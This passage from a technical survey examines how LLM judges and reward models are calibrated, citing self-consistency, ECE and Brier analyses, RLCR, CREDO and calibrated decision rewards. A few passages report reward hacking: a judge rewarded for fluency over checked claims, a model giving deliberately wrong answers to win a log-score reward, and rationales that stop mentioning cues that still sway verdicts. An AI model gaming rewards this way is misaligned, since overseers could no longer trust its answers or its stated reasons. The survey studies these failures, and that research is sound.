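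The same models scored incomplete reasoning too highly. After Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the steps from the middle of the solutions, the average completeness score was still about 3 out of 4. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) finds that both the fluency and the factual accuracy of reasoning strongly influence judges. A judge trained against such a grader could get more reward by writing fluently than by checking its claims. Reference reasons reduce this risk because the grader only has to compare two texts.

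A cue test before and after training could provide the missing evidence. Researchers could train one copy of a model on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and human reasons, then add date labels to responses neither copy had seen. If the second copy's verdicts shifted less than the first's, the human reasons would have improved its decisions. If they shifted just as much but its rationales mentioned the dates less often, the reward would have had the same effect as the penalty in Google's run.

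## Calibrated judges: what averaging over rationales does to confidence

A rationale affects how confident a judge is as well as which response it picks. In the word-limit example, a single run gives A a probability of 0.95, 0.90 or 0.20, while averaging over all the rationales gives 0.84.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose people prefer A in 84% of comparisons like this one. The judge draws its rationale at random, and the draw has no bearing on what people prefer, so for this comparison the differences between the three numbers are noise. The Brier score measures what that noise costs. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if people prefer A and 0 if they don't, so lower is better. For a stated probability q, the expected score is

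(q − 0.84)² + 0.134.

The second term comes from disagreement between people, and no judge can remove it.

| Confidence in A | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| From one random rationale: 0.95, 0.90 or 0.20 | 0.180 |
| Share of rationales that favour A: 0.90 | 0.138 |
| Average probability: 0.84 | 0.134 |

Averaging improves the expected score by exactly the variance between rationales, here 0.046. The inequality behind the evidence lower bound implies that averaging also improves the expected log-probability. But averaging can't correct an error that the rationales share. If people preferred A only 60% of the time, 0.84 would still be overconfident.

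### Self-consistency as approximate averaging

Self-consistency is the usual way to average over rationales. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 rationales per question and took the most common final answer. They treated the rationale as a latent variable and the vote as a way to sum over it. With Google's PaLM-540B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

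They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the rationale and answer, which gave only 59.9% accuracy. This weighting counts common rationales twice, as LaCoT's ranking method does, and also favours short rationales. Correcting the probabilities for length brought accuracy back to 74.1%, because the corrected weights were nearly equal.

The vote can also supply a confidence. *Program-Aided Reasoners (better) Know What They Know* (2023) uses the share of K sampled answers that match the chosen one:

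confidence = (number of matching answers) / K.

In the word-limit example, this share approaches 0.90 if the judge always gives the likelier verdict after each rationale, because nine rationales in ten favour A. If the judge instead samples its verdict, the share approaches 0.84, but with ten rationales the typical error is still 0.12, compared with 0.07 for averaging the ten probabilities directly.

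Self-consistency assumes that correct rationales agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. This assumption is reasonable for arithmetic, where mistakes lead to many different answers. A preference has only two possible verdicts, so any two rationales that reach the wrong one agree with each other. The sampled rationales also have to differ. A judge that always writes the bullet-list remark will report 0.90 however many times it runs, which is one argument for posterior samplers such as GFlowNets.

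### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts verdicts into M bins by confidence, usually ten, and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|,

where n_m of the N verdicts fall in bin m. If a judge gives ten verdicts at 80% confidence and ten at 60%, and six of each ten are right, its ECE is 0.10.

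A judge can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones. For example, a judge that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has an ECE of zero. The Brier score penalizes this because it scores each verdict separately.

Averaging can make ECE worse while improving the Brier score. Suppose every comparison has a clear right response, and a judge gives that response a probability of 0.9 after 90% of rationales and 0.1 after the other 10%. Each single verdict has 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so the ECE is zero. The average probability is 0.82, and the verdict based on it is always right, so the ECE rises to 0.18. But the Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.03. The averaged judge is more accurate but underconfident, and a developer could correct the underconfidence with a simple rescaling.

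A good ECE or Brier score doesn't show that a judge's rationales are sound. Suppose a second judge never counts words, but writes the bullet-list remark 91.4% of the time and praises B's detail the rest of the time. If the probability of choosing A after each of these rationales is the same as before, the second judge's average is also 0.84, so after averaging it has the same ECE and Brier score as the first judge.

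### How one rationale narrows the distribution

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, studied how a single rationale affects a judge's scores. A judge asked for a score from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each number. Most users take the most likely number, the mode. The researchers compared the mode with the mean, which weights each number by its probability, for GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

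Ties explain much of the difference. When the judges scored responses separately, the two responses had the same modal score on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those pairs, the mean still picked the right response about 70% of the time.

Asking for an explanation first narrowed the distributions. When GPT-4o scored responses separately on RewardBench, the average standard deviation was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent, using the mean.

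| Judge | Separate scores, with rationale | Separate scores, without | Direct choice, with rationale | Direct choice, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

The rationale hurt when a judge scored each response separately, especially for the small models. It helped the small models when they chose between two responses, probably because that task was too hard for them without reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge loses its initial uncertainty once it commits to one line of reasoning. This loss affects the mean more than the mode, because the mean uses the whole distribution. When Llama scored responses separately, dropping the rationale added 6.6 points with the mean and 2.6 with the mode.

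These results fit the argument for averaging but don't test it. Each judge wrote only its most probable rationale, so the mean was taken over the scores that could follow that one rationale, not over different rationales. In the word-limit example, this procedure would always give 0.90. The researchers note that they did not aggregate many runs with rationales, which might recover the lost spread.

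### Votes against stated confidence

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) sampled many rationales and compared the share of ten votes with the confidence the judge stated in words. They also trained a probe, a small linear model that predicts from the judge's internal state whether its verdict is right, using the Brier score as the loss. The table gives ECE for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without special training and for the larger J1 judge, which learned from verdicts alone.

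| Dataset | Judge | Stated | Vote share | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| PPE Correctness | J1 70B | 0.074 | 0.128 | 0.018 |
| PPE Preference | Qwen 32B | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| PPE Preference | J1 70B | 0.120 | 0.197 | 0.039 |
| RewardBench | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| RewardBench | J1 70B | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.140 |

Voting greatly improved Qwen's calibration on human preferences but made J1's worse. On another benchmark, vote shares understated Qwen's accuracy and overstated J1's. J1's ten rationales probably tended to reach the same verdict even when that verdict was wrong. J1's outcome-only training may not be the cause, because the Llama model it started from had a similar vote-share error on PPE Preference, 0.223. Voting also discards the probability within each rationale, so the comparison doesn't show how well a full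 average would do.

The probe was trained on PPE data and was too cautious on RewardBench, where most verdicts are right. Overconfident judges look well calibrated on such easy data, so Radharapu and colleagues caution against reading much into the good results for stated confidence on RewardBench.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can also target calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, combines correctness with the Brier score:

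R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance. In the word-limit example, choosing A with a confidence of 0.84 earns 0.71 on average, while choosing B with a confidence of 0.16 earns 0.03.

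The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but it can outweigh the reward for correctness. When it does, an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right earns less than a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. In a small prediction game, a model trained this way gave an invalid answer almost every time and had perfect calibration and zero accuracy. A judge that must choose between two responses has less to gain from deliberately choosing wrongly, because the worse response carries the same uncertainty as the better one and is less often right.

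The main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, a set of questions about several paragraphs of text. The other columns show averages over six datasets not used in training.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy (%) | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a trained confidence classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
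| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions while reducing accuracy only slightly. It halved the error on unfamiliar questions, but the remaining ECE of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to two incompatible answers.

The reward mattered more for calibration than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on other datasets. Adding an analysis to the model trained only on correctness lowered its ECE just from 0.37 to 0.34. They also trained classifiers to predict correctness from the models' outputs. Small classifiers did better when given RLCR's analyses, but a 7-billion-parameter one did about as well without them, so most of the useful information was already in the solution.

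The reward also encourages a judge to ignore its own rationale when stating a confidence. If the judge in the word-limit example always chooses A but states 0.95, 0.90 or 0.20 depending on its rationale, it receives an average reward of 0.66, compared with 0.71 for always stating 0.84. It could gain the difference by reasoning more consistently or by stating the same number whatever the rationale. Either would be consistent with Damani and colleagues' finding that several analyses of the same answer usually produced similar confidences and that averaging them helped only modestly.

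### Successors to RLCR

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, point out that a model writes its confidence by sampling digits, which adds variance. Their method, CREDO, avoids this sampling by using the relative probability of two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. It trains this confidence towards a weighted average of the answer's own result and the success rate of all the answers sampled for the same question. If six of eight answers are right and the two parts have equal weight, a right answer gets a target of 0.875 and a wrong one 0.375. The success rate is an average over rationales, so CREDO trains the confidence from a single run to partly reflect how often many runs would succeed.

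When Qwen3-8B models trained on code were evaluated on mathematics, their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.335 after training on correctness alone, 0.170 after RLCR and 0.117 after CREDO. In one run on mathematics, removing the written analysis raised ECE only from 0.094 to 0.096 but lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 70.9%. Writing about uncertainty seems to have improved accuracy more than calibration.

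*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that a calibration reward can lead to reward hacking on practical datasets when the reward for a right answer varies with the stated confidence.

Some judges are trained with similar rewards. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that earns 4 points for ranking two responses correctly and loses points when its scores differ from the reference scores. In 78% of training groups, every sampled verdict favours the same response, so the judge would learn nothing from them if only the verdict were rewarded. The penalty on scores still distinguishes between the samples, but it measures the accuracy of the scores, not whether a stated probability matches how often the judge is right.

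Reinforcement learning isn't necessary when the label is known, as it is in preference data. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that training the probability directly on a proper scoring rule, one that rewards honest probabilities, reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. The log-likelihood used to train LatentRM's scalar model is one such rule. On this view, a judge needs reinforcement learning only to train its rationale.

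### A calibrated reward with no rationale

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a judge of that kind, built by their employer, FuturixAI. The judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and an added output layer that assigns probabilities to a list of options. Given a mathematics problem and a solution, it outputs the probability that the final answer is correct, without access to the answer key and without generating any text.

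The researchers ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results. They then rescale the average p using two numbers, a and b:

reward = σ(a × log(p/(1−p)) + b).

They fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled solutions from other models, then kept both values fixed. To test the reward, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 mathematics problems for 100 steps of GRPO, changing only the reward between runs. The softmax judge in the table uses the same underlying model, prompt and rescaling procedure, but with the ordinary probabilities of the option letters. ECE is measured on the solutions Qwen3-1.7B wrote during training.

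| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 (%) | ECE of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | – |
| Random | 72.8 | – |
| Softmax judge | 75.5 | 0.141 |
| Calibrated decision model | 76.8 | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | – |

The calibrated reward matched the answer key, and the result with the random reward shows that training alone didn't produce the gain. It is less clear that calibration produced it, because the lead over the softmax judge is 1.3 points from a single run, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1.

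GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, so it depends heavily on whether the judge ranks them correctly. The rescaling can't change that ranking, because it never reverses the order of two probabilities. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that GPT-5's scores as a judge had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores across 5,000 prompts. But using those scores to pick the best of four responses achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice, because GPT-5 was better at telling prompts apart than responses to the same prompt. The decision model ranked solutions better than the softmax judge, which may explain any real advantage it had.

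Calibration also failed on the hardest problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another copy on 1,758 problems that the starting model usually got wrong. The judge gave the model's solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The trained copy scored 74.1% on MATH500, while one trained on the answer key scored 75.3%, though that gap could be chance. The rescaling was fitted on problems of mixed difficulty and did not work on a set where most answers were wrong. The researchers propose refitting it on about a hundred labelled hard solutions. They haven't tried this on the hard problems, but a similar refit for code reduced ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

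### Do calibrated rewards need written reasons?

The experiment is good evidence that a reward can be calibrated and useful without a written rationale, at least for checking answers in mathematics. It doesn't show that rationales are useless or harmful. Neither the judge tested nor the softmax judge writes a rationale, so the difference in ECE comes from how they produce their probabilities, and Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train with a judge that writes critiques. Their judge also reads a full worked solution, which may already contain the reasoning it needs, while a judge comparing two short stories has no such working to read.

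Human preferences are harder for their judge, but not for judges without rationales. On RM-Bench, after each method was rescaled on 100 labelled examples, the decision model had a Brier score of 0.160, while a Skywork scalar model trained on 26 million comparisons had 0.079 (lower is better). If a developer wants only a well-calibrated number, more labels may therefore help more than written reasons.

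A judge can point to a problem without writing a critique. Agnihotri and Kapoor also asked their model which step of a solution contained the first error. For 800 failed solutions, they had the original model try again from just before the flagged step and from just after it. It succeeded 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it. For randomly chosen steps, the two rates were about equal, so the flagged steps were often real errors. This test needs answers that a program can check, which most preference comparisons don't have.
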